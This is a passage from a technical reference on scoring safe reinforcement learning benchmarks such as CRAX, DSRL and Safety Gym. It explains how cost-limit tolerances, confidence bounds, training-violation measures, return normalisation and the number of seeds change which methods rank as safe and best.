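Tomilin and colleagues published the first row. The other two are this reference's own calculation from their averages. P3O leads under the published rule, and CRPO leads if costs up to 30 pass. FOCOPS keeps six wins throughout, but not the same six. These are the levels that change hands, with returns first and costs in brackets:

| Task and level | Winner under the published rule | Winner with a tolerance |
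|---|---|---|
| Reacher Reach, 3 | FOCOPS, 125.4 (24.2) | CRPO, 140.0 (25.0) |
| Point Goal, 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, 34.3 (24.9) | FOCOPS, 37.2 (25.1) |
| Point Circle, 3 | FOCOPS, 57.7 (24.0) | CRPO, 67.4 (25.3) |
| Point Goal, 3 | P3O, 56.0 (23.5) | FOCOPS, 63.6 (26.6) |
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, 2,443 (12.0) | CRPO, 2,824 (29.0) |
| Humanoid Velocity, 2 | P3O, 1,786 (18.1) | CRPO, 2,953 (30.0) |

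Half of these changes need a tolerance of only 0.3, just over 1% of the limit. On Reacher Reach, the result could even depend on whether "safe" means "below 25" or "at most 25", since CRPO's printed cost is exactly 25.0. CRPO's lead in the bottom row also depends on rounding. If CRPO's cost on the second level of Humanoid Velocity was 30.04 before rounding, P3O keeps that level and leads with seven wins to six each for the other two.

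CRPO gains most from a looser threshold because its costs tend to end slightly above the limit. The CRAX version switches between reward and cost steps exactly at the limit, with no safety margin. Under the published rule, it is safe on 58% of the 24 levels. Allowing costs up to 27.5 raises that to 88%, and allowing costs up to 30.0 raises it to 96%. Most of its failures under the published rule exceeded the limit by less than 6%, so a reader of the published table might think CRPO controls cost worse than it does.

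On the second level of Humanoid Velocity, CRPO's return was 65% higher than P3O's. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 1,245, which CRPO reduced by 97.6% and P3O by 98.5%, so only P3O met the cost limit of 25. Ranking P3O above CRPO is right if that limit is a real safety requirement, but hard to justify if it is only the customary number.

Allowing a tolerance is different from training with a higher limit. The re-scoring uses policies all trained with a limit of 25, so it helps only the methods that exceeded it. If every method trained with a limit of 30, those that stayed under 25 could use the extra allowance as well. PPO-Lagrangian's cost followed the limit when Tomilin and colleagues retrained it at 15 and 35, so its results would probably cluster around 30, and some would narrowly miss the limit at 30.1 instead of 25.1. For the same reason, announcing a tolerance of 20% beforehand would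 not make the ranking more stable if developers responded by aiming for 30.

Ray and colleagues apply the limit strictly when they rank single agents, but when they compare algorithms over many tasks, they accept an average violation "within noise of zero". They need that allowance because they count runs below the limit as zero violation, so those runs don't offset the excess from runs above it. A method that is exactly on the limit on average, with normally distributed noise, therefore has an average violation of about 0.4 standard deviations. A method can score zero only if every run stays within the limit.

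### Four rules for calling a method safe

Comparing the average cost with the limit is the simplest rule. There are three main alternatives:

- the upper end of a confidence interval for the average must be within the limit
- a stated share of training runs must be within it
- a stated share of episodes, or the average of the worst episodes, must be within it

They can rank the same two methods in opposite ways. Suppose the limit is 25 and each method has ten training runs.

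| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each run | nine at 20, one at 60 | five at 22.5, five at 25.5 |
| Average cost | 24 | 24 |
| Upper 95% confidence bound | 31.3 | 24.9 |
| Runs within the limit | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

X and Y both pass on the average, but only Y passes on the confidence bound, because its results vary little between runs. X has a much higher share of safe runs, although its one failure was far worse than any of Y's.

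#### A confidence bound on the average

With $n$ runs, an average cost $\bar C$ and a standard deviation $s$ between runs, the usual one-sided bound gives the condition

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\le d.$$

At 95% confidence, the factor $t$ is 1.83 for ten runs and 2.92 for three. If the runs have a standard deviation of 2 and the limit is 25, a method with ten runs must average 23.8 or less, and a method with three runs must average 21.6 or less. Under this rule, a method counts as unsafe until there is enough evidence that it is safe. The rule also gives developers a reason to do more runs, because a method with more runs can pass with an average closer to the limit.

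The effect on CRAX could be large. It can be estimated roughly by lowering the cut-off by 5%, to 23.75, since 5% is about the half-width of the intervals on Point Goal. P3O then has ten wins, CRPO has one, and two levels have no winner. FOCOPS has none, because all six of its wins under the published rule came with costs between 24.0 and 24.6. PPOCost, which does not use the limit, rises from one win to four because its fixed penalty happened to keep its cost well below 25 on several levels. A proper calculation would need each method's own interval on each task, but it would also favour methods whose costs are well below the limit.

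Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, judged the same policies by several of these rules. Their method ranks recorded episodes by a learned safety score, keeps the safest and trains a policy to imitate them. A sample of 200 episodes, each labeled as within or over the limit, guides how many to keep. On 15 DSRL tasks with five runs each, the policies' average cost was within the limit on 12 tasks. BC-Safe, which needs a label for every episode, also had an average cost within the limit on 12.

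Adding the published half-width of the 95% interval to each average breaks this tie, with Haroon and Fleming's method passing on 11 tasks and BC-Safe on 10. Haroon and Fleming's method no longer passes PointCircle1, where its cost was 17.5 ± 17.0 against a limit of 25. BC-Safe no longer passes Hopper, at 18 ± 14 against 20, or CarButton1, where the bound exceeds the limit by only 0.09. A confidence bound therefore changes where the cutoff falls, but a small difference can still decide whether a method passes.

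For their own method, Haroon and Fleming also calculated a stricter bound that holds for a finite sample without assuming normally distributed costs. By that bound, ten of the 15 tasks passed on every run. They calculated it from test episodes, so it applies to particular trained policies, whereas the interval over runs applies to what the method will produce when someone trains it again. If a paper reports "95% confidence" without stating whether the calculation is over episodes or runs, readers can't tell which of these it means.

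#### The share of safe training runs

A method's average cost can be within the safety limit even when some of its runs are unsafe. In one of Haroon and Fleming's tests, three runs of the Constrained Decision Transformer had costs of 0.0, 7.0 and 11.1 against a limit of 10. The average of 6.0 is well under the limit, but someone who trained only once could have ended up with the third, unsafe policy. Spoor and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah also had an average within the limit despite at least one unsafe run.

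Counting safe runs addresses this directly, but a few runs prove very little. If a fraction $p$ of all possible runs is unsafe, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all of them safe | Unsafe share of future runs could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
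| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. After three safe runs, the true failure rate may well be zero, but it could also be above 50%. One unsafe run in ten raises the bound from 26% to 39%, and with one in three, as in the example above, the bound is 86%. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs are unsafe would take 299 runs without a failure. Most published comparisons use three to ten runs per task, which is too few to show that a method is reliably safe in this sense.

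Counting runs also ignores the size of each violation. A run with a cost of 25.1 counts the same as one with 250, and a method whose average cost is exactly at the limit will have about half its runs slightly above it. Haroon and Fleming had a similar problem when they counted episodes. They certify a set of training episodes if, with 90% confidence, at most a quarter of them are over the limit. They could certify only four of the 15 tasks, although the policies were safe on average on 12. They attribute the difference to the yes-or-no labels, which treat a cost of 26 against a limit of 25 as fully unsafe. Evaluators who want to count runs should therefore ask developers to train for a limit somewhat below the real one, and should publish each run's cost alongside the count.

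#### Bad episodes

Since costs cannot be negative, an average of 25 guarantees that no more than half of the episodes reach 50 and no more than a tenth reach 250, but nothing stricter. Researchers call a limit on the probability of a bad episode a chance constraint, and they measure the average cost of the worst episodes with conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,C\mid C\ge q_\alpha\,\big]$$

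Here $C$ is the cost of one episode, and $q_\alpha$ is the cost that the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes reach or exceed. With $\alpha=0.1$, the measure is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

The share of episodes that exceed the cost limit and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can also rank policies differently. Suppose one policy has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 240 in the tenth, while another has a cost of 26 every time. With a limit of 25, the first exceeds the limit in 10% of episodes and the second in all of them, but the average cost of the worst tenth is 240 for the first and 26 for the second. The first policy may be preferable for a delivery robot that bumps into furniture, but the second is clearly better if a cost of 240 means a serious accident.

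On Haroon and Fleming's 15 tasks, the chance of an episode exceeding the limit was 22.4% for their method, 24.3% for BC-Safe and 62.7% for imitating all the data. They calculated these figures with the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives confidence limits for a proportion. Their method was safe on average on 12 of the 15 tasks but may still exceed the limit in more than a fifth of its episodes, partly because of the three tasks it failed.

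Collecting a test episode takes much less time than a training run. If a policy stays within the limit in all 128 test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use, the formula above gives an upper bound of 2.3% on its rate of bad episodes. Someone about to deploy one trained policy can therefore test it thoroughly, and should care more about its episodes than about the results of other runs, but someone choosing a method to train on a new robot needs the share of safe runs. The average over runs doesn't suit either purpose especially well, but it is a reasonable way to compare how closely methods follow a limit if it is reported with its uncertainty.

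### Violations during training

All four rules apply to the finished policy. Two methods can finish with the same return and cost after very different amounts of unsafe behaviour along the way. Tomilin and colleagues measure this with cumulative violation:

$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt$$

$\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the start and end of the measured period. The cumulative violation is the average excess over the limit, as a fraction of the limit. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 25 afterwards, the excess is 50 for a fifth of the time, so the cumulative violation is $0.2\times 50/25=0.4$.

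They pair it with reward efficiency, which measures how early in training a method earns its return:

$$\mathrm{RewEff}=\frac{1}{\hat R^{*}\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\hat R(t)\,dt$$

$\hat R(t)$ is the return after $t$ steps, and $\hat R^{*}$ is the highest final return among the compared methods on the task, excluding unconstrained PPO. A method that quickly reaches $\hat R^{*}$ and stays there scores close to 1. Adding a method with a higher final return raises $\hat R^{*}$ and so lowers every other method's score.

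Tomilin and colleagues calculated both measures for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O, the method with the most wins in CRAX, learned fastest on average, with a reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID-Lagrangian. But it was also the least safe of the four during training, with the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method broke the limit, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over training, even though its final cost was 19.3.

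The two Lagrangian methods have similar final results, but the same data show that PID-Lagrangian violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated it, as its designers intended. FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods to stay within the limit throughout training on Humanoid Velocity, but it barely learned to move. An agent that does nothing may also be perfectly safe, so a low violation score should be read alongside the return.

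#### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues had used a simpler measure, the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. It also counts costs below the limit. They argue that equal total cost usually means equal harm, whether or not a particular episode was over the limit. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode just met the limit. The table compares the two measures for three imaginary training runs.

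| Episode cost during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| always 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| alternating between 0 and 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Cost rate separates the first two runs, and cumulative violation separates the last two. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that cost rate misses such oscillation. They also note that a very long run can dilute a dangerous start, which is also true of cumulative violation. Cost rate is the better measure if each unsafe event does harm, but the excess above the limit is more informative if the limit marks a level that the equipment tolerates.

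#### Consecutive unsafe steps

Neither measure accounts for how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths of similar total cost near a forbidden zone. On one path the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, and on the other never more than three in a row. They argue that the long stay is more harmful and also less useful for learning, because brief crossings show the agent where the boundary lies.

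Their measure is the expected maximum of consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they find the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes collected between policy updates, then average over batches:

$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big]$$

$D$ is a batch, $\tau$ an episode in it, $m_\tau$ the length of its longest unsafe series and $l_\tau$ the length of the episode. Eckel and colleagues calculate this measure separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour later cannot hide a dangerous start. They can also average only the worst batches, as CVaR does.

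The measure suits harms that build up over time, such as overheating a motor or staying above a speed limit, but is less suited to collisions, where one step can do all the damage. Taking the maximum over a batch also makes the score depend on how many episodes the batch contains. Suppose that in half of all episodes the longest series of unsafe steps lasts a fifth of the episode, and that the other half have no unsafe steps. The EMCC is then 0.1 with one episode per batch and almost 0.2 with ten, although the behaviour is the same. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, two of the algorithms collected at least ten episodes per batch and the other three collected one, so batch size could explain part of any difference between the two groups. An evaluator could avoid this by calculating the maximum over the same number of episodes for every method.

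#### When these violations matter

If all the training happens in a simulator, a collision wastes only computing time, so it is right to rank methods by their finished policies. Lowering a method's rank because it crashed simulated robots would penalise exploration that harmed nobody. Ray and colleagues agree that unsafe exploration in a simulator is usually no concern. They developed their measures because they expected more training to move to the real world, since simulators cannot reproduce people or complex systems well enough.

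When an agent learns on real equipment, violations during training also do harm, and a table of final results omits them. P3O might then be a poor choice despite its eight wins. In many practical cases, most of the training happens in simulation, followed by a shorter period of adjustment on the real machine. Only violations in that second period do harm, and a method's violations when trained from scratch may not predict them. Measures of training violations don't apply to offline methods, which take no actions during training.

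Ray and colleagues also point out a limit of most current methods. An algorithm that discards old experience must keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them. Expecting zero violations from such an algorithm is unrealistic, so a comparison on this measure should include methods that store experience or learn a model of their surroundings.

### A hard cut-off or a margin

A hard cut-off at the limit has the advantage of being simple and hard to adjust later. Any reader can check whether 25.1 is below 25. If an evaluator allows some excess, someone has to decide how much. Given the CRAX counts, P3O's developers would have a reason to prefer the published rule, and CRPO's developers could argue for a tolerance of 20%. If they chose after seeing the results, each group could present its own method as the best. A hard cut-off also lets developers choose their own safety margin,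 for example by training for a limit of 23 if they want to be sure of meeting 25.

An evaluator can prevent any rule from being bent, including a tolerance or a confidence bound, by committing to it in writing in advance. Haroon and Fleming wrote down some of their predictions and decision rules before the runs concerned. They predicted that, in a test of an alternative to their method, no setting would meet the limit on three navigation tasks. They reported that this prediction was wrong on one of the three.

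A hard cut-off can also give unstable verdicts, because the evaluator applies it to a noisy average. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds could reverse the result on Point Goal under the same rule. A researcher who can add runs without saying so, or stop training at 300 million steps instead of 500 million, has almost as much freedom to influence the result as one who can choose the tolerance.

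A confidence interval accounts for the noise explicitly, but the evaluator must choose the confidence level, the formula, and whether the unit is a run or an episode. The method counts as safe if the whole interval is below the limit, unsafe if the whole interval is above it, and unsettled if the limit falls inside it. On the first level of Point Goal, with intervals extending about 1.25 either side of each result, FOCOPS at 25.1 and PPO-Lagrangian at 24.9 would both be unsettled. The evaluator could then report that FOCOPS had the higher return and that neither method had been shown to meet the limit, which reflects the evidence better than declaring PPO-Lagrangian the winner.

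## Putting returns and costs on a common scale

On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS's return was 2.9 points higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, a lead of 8%. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,443, an 8% lead would be about 200 points. If an evaluator averages the raw returns of the two tasks, the lead on Humanoid Velocity counts about 70 times as much as the same percentage lead on Point Goal, so the ranking depends almost entirely on Humanoid Velocity. That task gets the extra weight only because its designers happened to express reward in smaller units, not because it matters more.

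Evaluators rescale returns before averaging them. Rescaling can't change the order of methods on a single task, because every method's return goes through the same formula, so evaluators who only count how many tasks each method wins don't need to rescale. The choice of scale matters when an evaluator averages over tasks or weighs return against cost.

### Returns as a share of a range

For DSRL, Liu and colleagues take a minimum and a maximum return for each task and measure how far between them a policy gets:

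$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

$R_\pi$ is the policy's return, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed on the task. The published formula also multiplies by 100, but the tables use a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of range can determine how methods rank. Suppose method X has returns of 30 on one task and 2,000 on another, and method Y has returns of 24 and 2,600.

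| Range on task 1 | Range on task 2 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0 to 3,000 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 40 | 0 to 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Y leads with the wider range on task 1, and X leads with the narrower one. The difference between their averages shows why:

$$\bar R_Y-\bar R_X=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{24-30}{w_1}+\frac{2600-2000}{w_2}\right)$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the widths of the two ranges. The minimum return now affects the comparison only through the width. X's 6-point lead on task 1 becomes 0.15 if that task's range is 40 wide and 0.30 if it is 20 wide. Y's lead on task 2 is 0.20 in both cases, so X ranks above Y only if the task 1 range is narrower than 30.

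If the lowest recorded return is 20, even a useless policy might get 20 points, or the dataset might have no episodes from a bad policy. DSRL's episodes come from trained agents, so its lowest recorded return isn't necessarily what an untrained agent would get.

A policy's return can also fall outside the range. On AntVelocity, an offline method called BEAR-Lag has a normalised return of −1.01, which puts it below the worst recorded episode by about the full gap between the worst and best episodes. Its average over the other 20 Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 0.46, and including AntVelocity lowers that to 0.39.

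Tasks scaled to the same range can still differ in how much they affect a method's average. All seven DSRL methods score between 0.05 and 0.24 on CarPush2, but between 0.29 and 1.05 on HalfCheetahVelocity, so HalfCheetahVelocity can change the gap between two methods' averages four times as much.

### Returns relative to a reference agent

For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues divide by the results of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

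$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}\qquad\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\epsilon,\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)}$$

Here $\bar J_r$ is the relative return, $\bar M_c$ is the relative violation, and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The cost rate is likewise divided by PPO's cost rate. PPO's return and cost are averaged over the last five rounds of training to reduce noise.

A relative return is easy to interpret, since 0.5 means half of PPO's return. But it depends on how well PPO was trained. If PPO reaches 40 on task 1 and 3,000 on task 2 in the example above, Y leads by 0.73 to 0.71, as before. If PPO reaches only 25 on task 1, X leads by 0.93 to 0.91. A poorly trained reference agent makes every other method look better on that task and gives the task more weight in the average.

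Dividing by a reference also requires a meaningful zero. Suppose a policy has a return of 500 and PPO, the reference, has 1,000. The designers then add one point per step for staying upright. If neither policy falls in 1,000 steps, the returns become 1,500 and 2,000, and the relative return rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with no change in behaviour. The extra 1,000 points cancel out in DSRL's formula as long as the minimum and maximum rise by the same amount. If the reference return is negative, division reverses the order of the methods, so Ray and colleagues require all reference values to be positive.

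On either scale, a safe policy may be unable to score 1. Unconstrained PPO earns much of its return by ignoring the hazards, and the highest return recorded on a DSRL task can come from an unsafe episode. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that a method is poor or that no feasible policy can score higher.

### What a unit of cost means

DSRL scales cost by the limit instead of a range:

$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

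Here $C_\pi$ is the policy's cost, $\kappa$ is the cost limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the formula defined when the limit is zero. When the limit is 10 or more, as in DSRL's experiments, $\epsilon$ makes almost no difference, so the result is essentially the cost ratio, $C_\pi/\kappa$.

With a limit of zero, the formula becomes $1+C_\pi/\epsilon$, so the constant $\epsilon$ determines how large a violation appears. A cost of 3 gives a ratio of 4 if $\epsilon$ is 1, and 31 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1. A policy with zero cost gets a ratio of exactly 1, so it would fail Liu and colleagues' test, which requires a ratio below 1. For tasks with a limit of zero, the test has to be "at most 1" instead.

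Averages of cost ratios can give a misleading picture of which method does less harm. Suppose two tasks have limits of 5 and 40.

| Method | Cost at limit 5 | Cost at limit 40 | Average cost ratio | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 1.5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 72 | 1.4 | 32 |

Each method exactly meets one limit and exceeds the other, A by 5 units and B by 32, yet B looks safer by the average ratio.

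The two measures disagree because they weight a unit of cost differently. The cost ratio divides cost by the limit, so a unit counts eight times as much on the stricter task. That makes sense if the designer set a stricter limit because the events are more serious, for example if the limit of 5 is for hitting people and the limit of 40 is for driving on grass. It makes less sense if both tasks count the same kind of collision and one limit is stricter only because the task is easier.

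Total excess treats every unit of cost as equally harmful. That suits tasks that all count the same event, but most suites mix several kinds of event. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues assign a fixed cost to each step above a speed limit, while the cost of stepping into a hazard zone in Walker Pathway grows with how far the foot goes in. Adding these costs together assumes a relative weighting of speeding and misplaced feet that nobody has justified.

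Safety Gym's relative violation divides a method's excess cost over the limit by the excess cost of an unconstrained agent. If PPO has costs of 15 and 440 on the two example tasks, its excesses are 10 and 400, and the average violation is 0.25 for A and 0.04 for B. If PPO's costs are 55 and 80, its excesses are 50 and 40, and the averages become 0.05 for A and 0.40 for B. The order depends on how far PPO exceeds each limit, because this scale measures how much of the unsafe behaviour a method has removed. It is a reasonable measure of progress, but a poor guide to whether a policy is safe enough to use.

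The scales can give very different values for the same result. On the second level of Humanoid Velocity, CRPO's cost of 30 exceeds the limit by 5. Its cost ratio is 1.2, a violation of 20%, but its relative violation is 0.004 (5 divided by PPO's excess of 1,220).

The relative violation isn't meaningful when PPO itself meets the limit, as on the second level of Walker Pathway. The denominator there would be the constant $10^{-6}$, so a method with a cost of 25.1 would get a violation score of 100,000, which would dominate the average across tasks. An evaluator who uses this scale has to leave out tasks on which PPO meets the limit.

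### Where the reference values come from

The same formula can give different scores depending on where its reference values come from. DSRL fixes them for each task. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its values as the highest and lowest returns in the dataset. CRAX calculates reward efficiency by dividing by the best final return among the constrained methods compared. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses the best possible return, calculated with an optimisation solver.

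| Source of the reference value | Changes if a method is added | Changes if the dataset is altered | Other reasons it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum and maximum per task | no | no | a new release of the benchmark |
| Minimum and maximum of the dataset | no | yes | none |
| Unconstrained reference agent | no | no dataset involved | retraining or better tuning |
| Best compared method | yes, if it has the highest return | no dataset involved | retraining the best method |
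| Solver's optimum | no | no dataset involved | a change to the task itself |

#### The dataset

Liu and colleagues chose fixed values because DSRL's filters can change which episodes a dataset contains. Suppose the full data have returns from 0 to 40, and a policy trained on them reaches 24, a score of 0.60. A filter then removes the best episodes, leaving a maximum return of 30, and a policy trained on the remaining data reaches only 21. If the range came from the filtered data, this policy would score 0.70, higher than the first policy despite its lower return. With the range fixed at 0 to 40, it scores 0.53, which correctly reflects the drop in return.

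On the full DSRL datasets, the two definitions should give nearly the same scores, so the wording used by Keswani and colleagues may make no practical difference. The wording matters more in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also defines the range by the dataset and runs some tests on versions of the data with fewer expert episodes. Readers need to know whether the range stayed the same in those tests.

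#### The best compared method

If we divide each method's return by the highest return on that task, adding a new method Z can reverse the order of two existing methods, such as X and Y.

| Method | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Average before Z | Average after Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 2,000 | 0.885 | 0.750 |
| Y | 24 | 2,600 | 0.900 | 0.725 |
| Z | 10 | 4,000 | | 0.667 |

Adding Z moves X ahead of Y, although the results for X and Y are unchanged and Z ranks last. Z's high return on task 2 reduces Y's lead over X there from 0.23 to 0.15 on the common scale, while X's lead on task 1 stays at 0.20.

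Reward efficiency has the same weakness, although its reference excludes unconstrained PPO, which prevents the most obvious distortion. Tomilin and colleagues did not calculate the measure for Sauté, which they describe as close to unconstrained PPO on most tasks. Adding Sauté could therefore raise the reference to a return that no safe method can reach.

The same problem can affect a score that combines return and cost. Ramanujam and colleagues rescale both to between 0 and 1 within each task and calculate

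$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the rescaled return, $\tilde C$ is the rescaled violation, and $\alpha$ is the importance of return. They try 101 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and favour the algorithm that wins for the most values.

Suppose P has a return of 50 and no violation, and Q has a return of 100 and a violation of 30. With only these two algorithms, Q scores 1 on both scales and P scores 0, so Q wins when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. If the range also includes a third algorithm with a return of 50 and a violation of 3,000, Q's rescaled violation drops from 1 to 0.01, although its actual violation is still 30. Q then wins for almost every value of $\alpha$. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that their rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour algorithms with high returns.

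#### A solver's optimum

SafeOR-Gym consists of nine industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power generators and blending chemicals. Most versions involve no chance, and their rules are explicit equations, so a solver can find the highest return possible without violating any constraint. This reference value stays the same when someone adds a method, and unlike the other scales, it shows how much room for improvement remains.

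Ramanujam and colleagues call a problem solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm gets within 35% of the optimal return with a violation below 25. At least one algorithm did this on five of the eight problems they discuss in detail, but none did on blending or the two forms of production scheduling. If they had divided each return by the best compared method's return instead of the optimal return, some algorithm would have scored 1 on those three problems as well.

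Dividing a return by the optimum can mislead when returns are negative, as they are in many of these problems because the reward is minus the operating cost. If the optimum is −100, a return of −135 is 35% worse, but the ratio is 1.35, which looks like an improvement. Dividing the gap from the optimum by the optimum's absolute value avoids this. The solver also allows no violations, whereas the algorithms had a cost budget of 25, so an algorithm might exceed the "optimal" return by using its budget.

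One problem, scheduling maintenance for machines that fail at random, has no exact optimum of this kind. For this problem, the solver plans with every failure given in advance, which yields an upper bound on the average return. A real policy doesn't get this information, so even the best possible one may score below 1.

Solvers are of little help for simulated robots, whose physics is much harder to optimise exactly. For these robots, fixed values for each task are the best option, provided the benchmark publishes them and everyone uses them.

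### What an average cost ratio hides

A method with an average cost ratio below 1 can still be unsafe on some tasks. Bai and colleagues propose RCDT, which adds a self-adjusting cost penalty and other changes to the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). They compare it with nine other methods on DSRL, including BC-Safe, TraC and FISOR. TraC learns to imitate desirable episodes and avoid undesirable ones. FISOR tries to identify the situations from which an agent can still avoid every violation. The first column of figures below comes from their paper, and the others are calculated from their results on the 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

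| Method | Average cost ratio | Tasks with a ratio below 1 | Average without the four Circle tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.74 | 14 | 0.52 |
| TraC | 0.93 | 13 | 0.82 |
| RCDT | 0.95 | 13 | 0.76 |
| CDT | 1.09 | 9 | 0.91 |
| FISOR | 3.81 | 11 | 0.65 |

RCDT's average of 0.95 includes four tasks with ratios between 1.62 and 2.46, which are offset by very low costs on other tasks. Its average ratio is 0.24 on the five velocity tasks and 1.24 on the 12 navigation tasks. But staying far below a speed limit in one task doesn't make a robot safer in another task where it drives through hazards. Safety Gym's violation measure prevents this offsetting because it counts every cost below the limit as zero.

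A single task can also push an average over 1. CDT's average is 1.09, which Bai and colleagues describe as slightly over the threshold. Without CarCircle2, where CDT's ratio is 3.45, the average would be 0.94. CDT would then seem to pass, even though it exceeds the limit on seven of the remaining 16 tasks. RCDT controls cost better than CDT, but its four additional tasks with a ratio below 1 are stronger evidence of this than the averages.

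FISOR has by far the worst average, yet it keeps its ratio below 1 on two more tasks than CDT. The four Circle tasks, with ratios from 10.5 to 18.0, account for 87% of its total. Without them, FISOR has the second-lowest average in the table. A median would reduce the influence of these tasks, but it would hide a cost 18 times the limit, which a user would want to know about.

The choice of tasks can therefore change whether a method is judged safe. Keswani and colleagues report an average ratio of only 0.39 for FISOR on Safety-Gymnasium, even with a stricter limit of 10, but their nine tasks include none of the six on which FISOR's ratio is above 1 in Bai and colleagues' results. The choice also matters within Liu and colleagues' results. On three driving tasks chosen as representative, BC-Safe has ratios of 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25, which average 1.2. On all nine driving tasks, the average is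 0.58, and only the task with a ratio of 3.25 is above 1.

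## How many training runs, and how they are tuned

Every return and cost in a published comparison comes from a few training runs, usually three to ten, and depends on the settings chosen for those runs. Training the same methods again, or with different settings, can change their ranking.

### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It affects the initial weights of the policy network, the starting positions and hazard layouts the agent meets, the random actions it tries, and the order of the training data. Small differences can grow because the agent learns from data its own policy collects. A robot that happens to reach a goal early gets more practice at reaching goals, while one that hits several hazards first may learn to stay still. In offline learning, every seed uses the same recorded episodes, so the policy doesn't affect the data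 it learns from, but the initial weights and the order of the data still vary.

A claim about a method is a claim about what it will produce when someone trains it again, so the evidence for it consists of training runs. Test episodes only show how one trained policy behaves. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the variance of a method's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

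where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between policies from different runs and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. More test episodes reduce only the second term.

Results can vary widely between training runs of the same method. Tetteh and Fleming (*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026) gave PPO-Lagrangian a reward bonus based on how well an image of the driving scene matches written descriptions of safe driving. On the hardest of three settings in the MetaDrive simulator, they trained ten policies with the bonus and ten without it, then tested each in 50 episodes. Without the bonus, the catastrophe rate (the share of episodes whose cost is more than four times the limit of 25) averaged 31.6% but ranged from 14% to 60% between runs.

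The standard error of that average is 4.1 percentage points. Treating the 500 episodes as independent draws would give 2.1 points, about half the true uncertainty. Doubling the episodes per run would reduce the error only to about 3.8 points, while doubling the runs would reduce it to 2.9.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) made this problem widely known with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

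### Twenty runs per method

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty falls with more runs. They trained each of eight methods 20 times on the easiest level of each of the eight CRAX tasks, a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. For each number of runs, they calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score. They averaged this percentage over the methods and over return and cost.

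The half-width of the confidence interval was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that further runs add little on most tasks, although they used ten for their main results. But further runs are useful for close comparisons. The usual formula for the half-width is $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $s$ is the standard deviation between them. The factor $t$ falls from 12.7 with two runs to 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five, which explains some of the steep early drop. By the same formula, going from five runs to ten would reduce the half-width by another 40%, from 22% to about 13%. That reduction matters when the leading method is ahead by 8%, as FOCOPS was on Point Goal.

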